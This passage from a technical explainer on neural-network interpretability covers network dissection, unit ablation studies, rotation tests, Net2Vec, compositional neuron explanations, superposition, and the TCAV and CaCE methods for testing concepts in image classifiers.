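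Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units whose labels fitted better than the average for their block, which left just over 300 units per block. This makes the mix of concepts easy to compare but largely hides whether some blocks or models have more interpretable units than others.

Zhou and colleagues found in 2014 that a network trained only to classify places develops detectors for objects. Conversely, *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports that the most interpretable units in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's object labels responded to places, such as kitchens and highways.

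### How good a detector is a labelled unit?

The VGG-16 network dissected in 2020 developed an airplane detector, unit 150, although "airplane" was not one of its training classes. Five of those classes concern aviation (airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways), but their photographs don't always show an airplane. On ImageNet, the unit detected airplanes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, despite its low IoU.

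Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes that the unit detects and the share of other objects that it correctly rejects. If both shares were 85.6%, applying the rule to all of ImageNet would give about 84 false alarms for every airplane detected, because airplanes make up only two of its 1,000 classes.

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that even the most selective units in AlexNet missed many examples of their object, responded to many other objects, or both. Units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that other researchers had called object detectors did no better. The paper concludes that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

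The disagreement is partly about the word "detector". Unit 150 carries a good deal of information about airplanes but would be a poor airplane detector on its own. It doesn't have to work alone, because later layers combine its output with those of 511 other units.

### Do selective units matter?

In 2018 Morcos and colleagues questioned whether units that respond to one kind of thing are important at all. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

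selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μ₋ₘₐₓ) / (μₘₐₓ + μ₋ₘₐₓ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₋ₘₐₓ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on the other classes scores 2/4, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

They then ablated units, setting them to zero without retraining the network, and measured how much worse it did on test images. If the network depended mainly on selective units, ablating them should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the less selective units mattered more, though nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained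 on ImageNet, selective units again mattered no more than others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, and that such units might even harm a network. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general. This matters for network dissection because a perfect bed detector would respond to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels alike, so its class selectivity could be modest.

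Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that losing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, ablating a unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

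Overall accuracy can barely change when accuracy on one class falls sharply, because it is an average over all classes. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 reduces the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

With 365 classes, accuracy on at least one is likely to drop by chance, whatever one silences. Zhou and colleagues therefore also silenced random combinations of units, which lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class less than silencing single units did. Picking the worst of many classes therefore doesn't fully explain the drop from silencing single units.

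Class selectivity predicted the damage to the worst-hit class well, even though removing more selective units did less damage overall. A unit's IoU with its best concept also predicted this damage, but less strongly. The researchers think this is because a unit for a concept such as "bed" contributes to many classes.

The two groups' measurements therefore agree, and the dispute is over what counts as important. Overall damage is the natural measure for shrinking a network without losing accuracy, but damage to the bedroom class matters more for explaining how the network recognises bedrooms.

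Ablating one unit at a time can also underestimate what the units do. If two units carry the same information, the network can lose either one with little damage. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that removing pairs of units from a small digit classifier did more damage than the two single removals added together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites such redundancy as a reason single-unit studies can mislead.

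Ablation also cannot settle Morcos and colleagues' suggestion that selective units are harmful, because it tests only a finished network that learned with those units in place. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training, using a technique that can also encourage it.

According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), more class selectivity made networks better at resisting adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool them, while less selectivity made them better at handling natural distortions. The paper's own experiments indicate that selectivity is important for learning in the early epochs.

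### The ski-resort experiment

In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended ablation to groups of units in the VGG-16 places network. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in conv5_3 by how much accuracy on that class fell when they ablated each one alone. They used training images for the ranking and separate validation images to measure the effect of removing groups, so that the result would not depend on chance features of the training images.

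The experiment measured the classifier's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other places, where guessing gives 50%, and its ordinary accuracy at choosing among all 365 classes, where guessing gives 0.27%.

| Units left in conv5_3 | Ski resort against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
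| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

After those 20 units were removed, the network could barely tell a ski resort from anything else, though its overall accuracy was nearly unchanged. When only those 20 were kept, it could still recognize ski resorts but lost most of its ability to classify other places. The 20 units are therefore close to both necessary and sufficient for this class, at least within conv5_3.

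The network also uses these units to recognize scenes other than ski resorts, which is unsurprising if they respond to things like trees and houses. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, and a single class could account for at most 0.27 points of that drop, even if the network got every example wrong, so other classes must have lost accuracy too.

Bau and colleagues found the same pattern as for ski resorts when they repeated the experiment for all 365 classes, choosing a separate set of 20 units for each. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. In AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues had found that removing 5 well-chosen units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing 10 lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing random units made almost no difference.

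An experiment with adversarial attacks supported the same conclusion. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that it looked unchanged, but the network classified it as a bedroom. Its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while its units for beds, heads and sofas became more active in places where the photograph showed no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activations changed most were those important to the original class or the false one.

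### What ablation shows about a label

Ablation shows that a unit contributes to the network's output, which a high IoU alone cannot show. The size of the effect depends on how the experiment is done. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. Meyes and colleagues found that a VGG-19 regained most of its lost accuracy after brief retraining, even with up to 80% of the filters in a layer removed. A trained network can therefore rely on a unit that the task does not require.

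Ablation gives much weaker evidence about a unit's label than about whether the classifier uses the unit. The four most important units for ski resorts are labelled "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree", so it is natural to conclude that the network recognises ski resorts by finding these things. Bau and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, describing the object detectors as breaking scene recognition into simpler problems.

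But ablating a unit removes its response to everything, including things its label doesn't cover. If the "snow" unit responded to any large white surface, ablating it could lower accuracy on ski resorts just as much. The accuracies in the table would be the same if the units had different labels, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on accuracy.

Other results do connect units' labels with how the classifier uses them. In the VGG-16 network, units that were important to more classes tended to have higher IoU scores. Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict which class's accuracy would fall most when a unit was removed, using only the unit's overlap scores with all the Broden concepts. They fitted the prediction on three AlexNets and tested it on two others with different starting weights. The prediction was correct for 38.67% of the units, choosing from 365 classes. The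 overlap scores therefore carry information about what a unit does for the classifier, though the prediction used all of a unit's scores, not just its best label.

Labels can be tested more directly in a network that generates images, because the images show whether removing the labelled units removes the object. Bau and colleagues took a generator of church scenes and removed the 20 units in one layer that best matched "tree". The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% over 10,000 images, while the buildings stayed intact, with walls and windows appearing where trees had stood in front of them. A classifier outputs only class scores, so a lower score for "ski resort" after removing units could mean that the network no longer detects snow, or that it no longer detects something else that often appears with snow.

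## Is a single unit the right place to look for a concept?

Network dissection assumes that single units represent concepts, but a network could just as well use fifty units together to represent a wheel.

Four years before network dissection, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that single units have no special status. They collected the images that activated a unit most strongly, then did the same for random directions, which are sums of all the units in a layer with randomly chosen weights. In a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, the images for a random direction seemed to share a theme just as clearly as the images for a unit. If random directions are as good as units, the label "wheel" may still be accurate for a unit, but there is no reason to prefer units over any other set of directions.

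### The rotation test

Szegedy and colleagues had judged the images by eye. Bau and colleagues tested the claim by counting detectors. They took the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on places and replaced them with 256 random mixtures of the same units:

r = Q f(x)

Here f(x) is the vector of original activations, and Q is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates the activation space without stretching it. The rotated activations are r = Qf(x). The next layer first undoes the rotation so that the network's predictions stay the same. If g is the rest of the original network, the new version is g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which equals g(f(x)) because Qᵀ reverses Q.

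Two units are enough to show the effect. Suppose that one responds to wheels and the other to snow, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

r₁ = (wheel + snow)/√2 and r₂ = (snow − wheel)/√2

For a wheel, the original activations are (1, 0) and the new ones are (0.71, −0.71). For snow, (0, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71). The first new unit responds equally to wheels and snow, so neither label describes it well. No information is lost, since we can recover the wheel activation exactly by computing (r₁ − r₂)/√2, where r₁ and r₂ are the new activations.

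The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original, and the count fell steadily as the rotation grew. If concepts lay along most directions, rotation should have changed which concepts the units detect but not how many. Zhou and colleagues report a significant drop in a second network too. For most concepts, they found that the best original unit matched the concept better than the best rotated one.

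The two results are compatible because the top images for a random direction can resemble one another even if the direction's active regions match no labelled concept across the whole dataset.

The size of the drop depends partly on the cut-off, though, so an 80% drop in the number of detectors could come from a smaller drop in overlap. If a rotation lowered every IoU score by 60%, only detectors that started at 0.10 or higher would still pass the 0.04 cut-off. Roughly 17 of the 99 detectors in MIT CSAIL's list started that high, so the count would fall by about 83%.

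The likely reason single units are special is that the step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each unit separately. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without this step. Rotating the first layer's output and adjusting the second layer to match would leave the results unchanged, so a single unit could represent anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term "privileged basis" for layers whose units have special status. Training such a layer encourages features to line up with units, but they often don't.

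The rotation test supports the view that units are better places to look for a concept than random directions, but it does not show that each concept is represented by a single unit. A random direction blends all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 each. A carefully chosen mixture of three or four units might still match a concept better than any single unit does. Bau and colleagues say that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units.

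In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's original units with random rotations of them and with the best rotation they could find. They studied 12 language models rather than image classifiers, and measured how well the units of one model matched those of another. The original units matched better than random rotations for every pair of models, but only slightly, with an average score of 0.27 against 0.25. They scored well below the best rotation. The paper cites earlier work which found that the units of vision networks also match across systems better than randomly rotated ones do.

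### How many units does a concept need?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from the concept instead of the unit. For each concept in Broden, they learned how to combine all the units in a layer so that the combination marks the concept's pixels:

M(x; w) = σ(Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

The term in square brackets is 1 where unit k exceeds its usual 0.5% threshold and 0 elsewhere, and wₖ is the unit's learned weight. The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel counts as part of the concept if that value is above 0.5. For "wheel", units that respond to tyres and spokes might get positive weights, while a unit that responds to round windows might get a negative one. Using a single unit is the special case where all the other weights are zero.

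They learned the weights on one part of Broden and measured IoU on another. In a separate test, they used a weighted sum of each unit's average activation to predict whether the concept was anywhere in the picture. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the combination did at least as well as the best single unit for most concepts:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
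| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting that it is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Most of the exceptions seem to arise because the weights were hard to learn, not because a single unit represents the concept. Many of these concepts had between 10 and 100 training images, and others covered less than 1% of the image on average.

Fong and Vedaldi then limited the number of conv5 units in each combination. Performance at marking pixels peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The figure of 8 may be too low, because training for parts and materials became unstable with more units. For detecting whether a concept was present, about 15 units were enough for scenes, and performance on most other categories levelled off by 50.

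These numbers fit well with the rotation test. A concept that needs 8 or 16 of 256 units is spread across several units, but not evenly over the whole layer. In conv5, a unit's own IoU with a concept also correlated significantly with its weight in the combination for 82% of concepts.

Combining units improved scores five- or sixfold for networks trained without human labels, compared with two- to fourfold for networks trained with them. The self-supervised networks that had few object detectors in the 2017 counts may therefore have represented more objects than those counts suggested, using more units for each.

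A single unit can also be the best match for several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi picked the best unit for each concept and counted how often they picked each unit. In conv1, about 15% of the units were each the best unit for segmenting at least 20 concepts, while in most layers many units were never the best for any concept. Some sharing is unavoidable, because they tested 682 concepts and conv5 has only 256 units. The concepts that share a unit may also be related. One conv5 unit scored well on sheep, horses and cows, and appears to respond to the torsos of farm animals, which Broden has no label for.

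One weakness of Net2Vec is that it calculated IoU only over images that contain the concept, so responding to images without the concept did not lower the score of a unit or a combination of units. Another is that a concept's weights depend on the task they were trained for. The concept with weights most similar to those of "wheel" was "bicycle" when the weights were trained to mark the concept's pixels, but "headlight" when they were trained to detect whether the concept was present.

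A concept may also need more than one set of weights. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) learned separate weights for each image in six networks, including transformers. The weights for one concept often formed several clusters, such as near cars and distant cars, and the clusters for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. A single set of weights averages over these differences, as do the concept activation vectors used in TCAV.

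### Describing a unit with a formula

Another way to deal with units like the one for farm animals is to keep the unit and allow a richer label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes units with logical formulas that join Broden concepts with "or", "and" and "and not". The score is still IoU, and a formula with one concept is the same as a network dissection label.

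Suppose that a unit is on for 40 thousand pixels in total, and that no pixel has both the label "water" and the label "river". The areas are in thousands of pixels:

| Formula | Area of the formula | Overlap with the unit | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| water or river | 90 | 32 | 98 | 0.33 |
| (water or river) and not blue | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |

Adding "river" covers 12 thousand more of the unit's active pixels. Excluding blue loses 2 thousand active pixels but removes 38 thousand inactive ones. These areas are invented, but Mu and Andreas found the last formula for a real unit, which responds to water that isn't blue.

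With three connectives and about 1,200 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas with exactly three concepts, far too many to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. Their search keeps the ten best formulas of one length, extends each with every concept and connective, and again keeps the ten best.

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" describes each unit with a logical formula that can combine several concepts. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on places, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. Network dissection labels one of these units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula reached 0.12 and a ten-concept formula 0.17. The longest formula lists pitches, courts and baseball fields, which makes it clear that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

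Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units with their ten-concept formulas. They judged that 88 of the units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination:

- 50 responded to things with an obvious connection, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 responded to something visual that the words conceal. The formula "cradle or autobus or fire escape" describes a detector for vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label.
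- 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as the water that isn't blue.

The other 40 units (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated concepts. The vertical rails unit shows how much this classification depends on judgement, because a reader who saw only the words might have called it polysemantic.

### Weaker activations

All these formulas describe the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. The clustered explanations of La Rosa and colleagues also cover weaker activations. They use the k-means algorithm to sort a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, then search for the best three-concept formula for each range.

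In the ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest. Most formulas for the weakest range were lists of common colours, such as "black or blue or grey", and the researchers got the same kind of formula from untrained networks. They treat these formulas as default labels, which the search returns when activations are effectively random, so the higher IoU does not show that weak activations have clearer meanings. They found default labels for 93% of units in the weakest range and 37% in the next, but almost never in the three strongest.

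Large areas explain the high scores. If a unit is on for 40% of all pixels and a formula covers a random 40%, their expected IoU is about 0.16/0.64 = 0.25. That would be an excellent score for a unit that is on for 0.5% of positions, but in the weakest activation range it may be due to chance.

In the stronger ranges, many units became more specific as activation rose. Moderate activations matched general things such as buildings or sky, and high activations matched particular objects, often surrounded in the image by the moderate activations. One unit responded to streets across these ranges, in increasingly specific settings. Another matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

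When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units over their full range of activations, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic, compared with Mu and Andreas's 31% for the strongest activations. Some of the increase is automatic, since five formulas offer more chances than one to find something unrelated. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective.

### Does a longer formula describe a unit better?

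A longer formula can hardly score worse, because the search can always keep the shorter one. The arithmetic of IoU also makes it easy to improve a low score. Suppose that adding "or c" to a formula brings in new pixels, and that the unit is on for i of them and off for e of them. The overlap grows by i and the union by e, so the score rises whenever

i/e > the current IoU

At an IoU of 0.05, the new concept raises the score if the unit is on for more than one in 21 of the added pixels. That is nearly ten times the unit's average rate of 0.5%, so the concept must have some association with the unit. But the unit can be off for about 95% of the added area, and with over a thousand concepts to choose from at each step, the search will often find one that qualifies.

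La Rosa and colleagues found that lengthening labels from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the unit's active area that the label covered only rose from 14% to 15%. They also hid everything in the picture except the regions the label describes, and compared the unit's activations before and after. The similarity was slightly lower with the longer labels, falling from 0.62 to 0.57, so by this measure they were no better at capturing what activates the unit.

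Mu and Andreas also point out that longer formulas distinguish units better. With one concept per label, only 42% of the labels were unique to one unit, while with ten concepts all of them were. This is weak evidence that the units are specialised, because two units would share a label only if all ten concepts matched, and even very similar units could easily differ on one.

Mu and Andreas's better evidence comes from editing pictures. The unit for non-blue water contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when they turned the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". The same edit fooled several other networks. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", as the formula for one unit had suggested, but only in the network they had studied. In these cases the formulas led to correct predictions about the classifier, which would be unlikely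 if they merely fitted the probe images. However, these examples were selected, and Mu and Andreas warn against treating formulas as causal proof.

Beam search might also miss the best formula, since a concept that scores poorly at the first step may be part of a high-scoring combination. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU for a given length. For each partial formula, the search calculates upper and lower limits on the score that any extension could reach. It discards a formula when its upper limit is below another's lower limit, so it avoids scoring most possible formulas.

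For formulas of up to three concepts on Broden, beam search returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet-161. Among the ResNet units where beam search missed the optimal formula, using that formula raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077. The scores are therefore low mostly because the units respond to things that short combinations of Broden's concepts do not capture, not because beam search misses better formulas.

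Some of the disagreements were between formulas with the same IoU. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", and the optimal search described it as "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The formulas differ only for pictures of a ball pit in a dining room, where the first implies that the unit doesn't respond to the ball pit and the second implies that it does. Broden has no such pictures, so IoU can't distinguish the two formulas.

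La Rosa and Gilpin note that, with no limit on formula length, the best achievable IoU would approach 1. Any unit, however incoherent, would then get a high score. Researchers usually stop at three concepts, which keeps the formulas readable but doesn't establish whether the third concept belongs in the formula. Scoring formulas on images that the search did not use, as Fong and Vedaldi did for their weights, would help to show whether a formula describes the unit or only fits the images used in the search.

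### More features than units

Researchers noticed mixed units before they had formulas to describe them. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), the image generated to activate one fc6 unit combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. A widely discussed explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents, whether or not people have a name for it.

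With more features than units, they can't all have a unit each, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) concludes that units must then be polysemantic. For example, a layer with two units could store three features as directions:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| wheel | 1 | 0 |
| snow | 0 | 1 |
| dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Suppose unit 1 responds to wheels and dogs, which are unrelated, and unit 2 responds to snow and dogs. If only one of these features is present, later layers can identify it from the ratio of the two activations. But a snowy wheel gives activations of (1, 1), which point in the same direction as those for a dog. This confusion between features is called interference, and it causes little trouble if the features seldom occur together. Most pictures contain very few of the things a network can recognise, so a network can gain more from representing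 more features than it has units than it loses through interference.

*Toy Models of Superposition* gives examples of small networks that do this. In larger networks, superposition would explain why Net2Vec needs several units for most concepts and why the same units serve many concepts. It also limits how well a weighted sum can work. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. Methods that search for a small set of active features can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions but activate only a few at a time, grew out of this idea.

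However, a unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which the features are at right angles but don't line up with the units. In Bau and colleagues' rotated layer, the units mix concepts far more than the original units do, but the layer stores the same information in the same number of dimensions.

A unit that responds to several concepts can sometimes be split. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a method by Hesse and colleagues that divides a polysemantic channel into several channels, each responding to a single concept. The method works because the concepts reach the channel through different patterns of activity in the previous layer, so for these channels, at least, the concepts are still separate in that layer.

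## How is a concept tested as a direction in a layer?

Net2Vec can find the combination of units that best marks wheels, but this doesn't show whether the classifier uses wheels to recognise a police van. TCAV, the method by Kim and colleagues that ACE uses to rank its concepts, tests this by measuring how a concept's direction affects the class score.

### From example pictures to a direction

To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and counts a picture as striped if the total is positive. The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary through activation space. The concept activation vector, or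 CAV, is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Its coordinates are the classifier's weights, rescaled so the vector has length one.

The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and a few pictures may be enough to test it. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. Earlier visualisations of dumbbells had also shown an arm holding the weight.

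The linear classifier's accuracy on new pictures shows whether the layer encodes the concept. Colours were easy to separate in every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in later layers, similar to the order network dissection found. The researchers also ranked pictures by how closely their activations pointed along a CAV. A CAV learned from pictures of chief executives ranked pinstripes highest in a set of striped pictures, so it had evidently learned something about suits or ties.

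For closely related concepts, one can replace the random pictures with pictures of the alternatives, such as dots and meshes when testing stripes. The result, called a relative CAV, separates stripes from those other textures.

### From a direction to a score

Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the rest of the network up to the zebra score (before softmax), and v the CAV. The sensitivity of the zebra score to stripes is the directional derivative:

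S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h comes from one backward pass, as in a saliency map, but the pass stops at the chosen layer instead of continuing to the pixels. The sensitivity is the dot product of this gradient and the CAV.

Suppose that a layer has only two units. For one zebra picture the gradient is (2, −1), so the first unit raises the zebra score and the second lowers it. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), then:

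S(x) = 2 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = 0.4

A step of length 0.1 along the CAV would raise the zebra score by about 0.04.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the sensitivity is positive:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

If five zebra images have sensitivities of 0.4, 0.01, 0.2, 0.05 and −3.0, four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs, so 0.01 contributes as much as 0.4. The mean sensitivity is −0.47, because the last image outweighs the others.

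Kim and colleagues point out that the score could also take into account the sizes of the effects. Ignoring them makes the score easy to read and keeps a few extreme images from dominating it. But a score near 1 then means that the effect is consistent, not that it is large. A concept would get a score of 1.0 even if it raised the classifier's zebra output by only a negligible amount for every zebra picture.

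### Ruling out meaningless directions

Any two sets of pictures will produce a CAV, even if both are random. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5, the score one would expect if the direction had no consistent effect. They halve the usual significance threshold to allow for testing two hypotheses. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" but failed the test.

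In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) estimate the neutral score rather than assuming it is 0.5. They also train CAVs to separate one random set from another, and compare the scores of the concept CAVs with those of the random ones. They train 30 CAVs per concept and compare the scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to differ in variance, with a significance threshold of 0.01. The neutral score is often very close to 0.5 anyway.

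With hundreds of runs, even a small difference can be statistically significant. For example, if scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 across 500 runs, a mean of 0.52 would be more than four standard errors above 0.5. The runs also usually share the same concept pictures, so the test accounts for chance variation in the random pictures but not for the choice of striped ones.

### Captions and saliency maps

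Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they could check what the network relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption in each, and trained four networks on versions with different amounts of noise in the captions. With no noise, every cab picture contained the word "cab". With 30% noise, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead.

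A network trained on such pictures could learn to use the object, the caption or both. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions, where accuracy should stay high only if the network relies on the object. They then trained one CAV for the object and another for the caption. For the caption CAV, they used pictures in which they kept the caption and shuffled all the other pixels.

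For cabs, the networks relied more on the object than on the caption at every noise level, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the object.

Fifty people recruited through Mechanical Turk used saliency maps to judge how important the object and the caption in a picture were to a network. Each person worked on one network, trained with either 0% or 100% noise, and saw two kinds of saliency map. In each task, they rated the importance of both features after looking at four pictures with their maps. They correctly identified the more important feature only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

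This is good evidence that saliency maps are hard to read for this purpose. It doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because nobody in the test saw a TCAV score. The question also suited TCAV, since the researchers knew in advance which two concepts to compare.

### Grading eye disease

In a medical example, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Doctors assign grades from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low score.

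For grade 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, as it should be, but also for HMA, a sign more typical of grade 2. The network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to reduce the weight the network gives HMA for grade 1.

The TCAV score shows a disagreement between the network and medical practice, but it is a weaker explanation of the error than it seems. If HMA raises the grade 1 score, that alone should make the network mistake grade 2 for grade 1, which is the opposite error. HMA might raise the grade 2 score even more, but TCAV can't show this because it ignores the size of the effect.

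### When concepts occur together

A layer can carry information that the later layers ignore. TCAV is meant to deal with this by measuring the concept's effect on the class score as well as the accuracy of the linear classifier, but this works only if the CAV represents the intended concept and nothing else.

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, tested this on pictures of a single bar. The classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour, red or green. Because the researchers generated the pictures themselves, they could change the colour, keep everything else fixed, and measure the causal effect on the output:

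CaCE = E[output | do(concept present)] − E[output | do(concept absent)]

Here E is an average over images, and "do" means that someone sets the concept by intervention instead of selecting images that happen to have it. The researchers varied how often each kind of bar was red in the training data:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal effect of colour | TCAV score |
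|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In another run, with 90% of horizontal and 10% of vertical bars red, the network again learned to ignore colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. If most of the red examples are horizontal bars, a linear classifier can separate them by orientation as well as by colour, and the "red" CAV will partly mean "horizontal".

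Goyal and colleagues conclude that TCAV overestimates the importance of correlated concepts. The last three rows are weak evidence for this, because the two measures have different scales. A TCAV score of 0.96 next to a causal effect of 0.39 could mean that colour has a moderate effect on nearly every image. The cases with no causal effect are much stronger evidence, although tiny positive sensitivities could contribute to their TCAV scores.

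Measuring a concept's causal effect requires pairs of pictures that differ only in that concept. Real photographs seldom come in such pairs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce them. Their better version came close to the true effects for the bars, with estimates of 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59 for the four rows above. But a generative network can also learn that cars and bicycles go together, and add one when it is used to add the other.

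Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" became more alike, and "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", whose definition doesn't involve colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles correctly, so the researchers think it probably didn't use red. Perfect accuracy doesn't quite prove that, because red is a reliable sign of a triangle in these data and the network could have used it alongside shape.

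### Finding a cleaner direction

The linear classifier can also distort the direction. Suppose that stripes raise the first of two units and leave the second alone, so the true direction is (1, 0), and that bright light raises both units by equal and widely varying amounts. Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the effect of the light and so separates striped pictures from the others best, which gives a CAV close to (0.71, −0.71). If the gradient is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 along the true direction but −0.71 along this CAV, so the CAV gives the wrong sign even though it separates the pictures better.

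Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend a simpler calculation that avoids this:

v = average activations of the concept pictures − average activations of the other pictures

One study compared two kinds of concept activation vector (CAV), one from a linear classifier and one from a difference of average activations. It measured how well each matched the true concept direction, using pairs of pictures with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16, on three datasets, the difference of averages matched the true direction better, but the linear classifier separated the pictures better. A CAV that separates pictures accurately may therefore not match the concept's true direction.

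The difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets. If most of the striped pictures show animals, the difference will partly represent "animal" too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) says that, to isolate a confounding feature, all the example pictures should usually come from one class. The two sets then don't differ in class.

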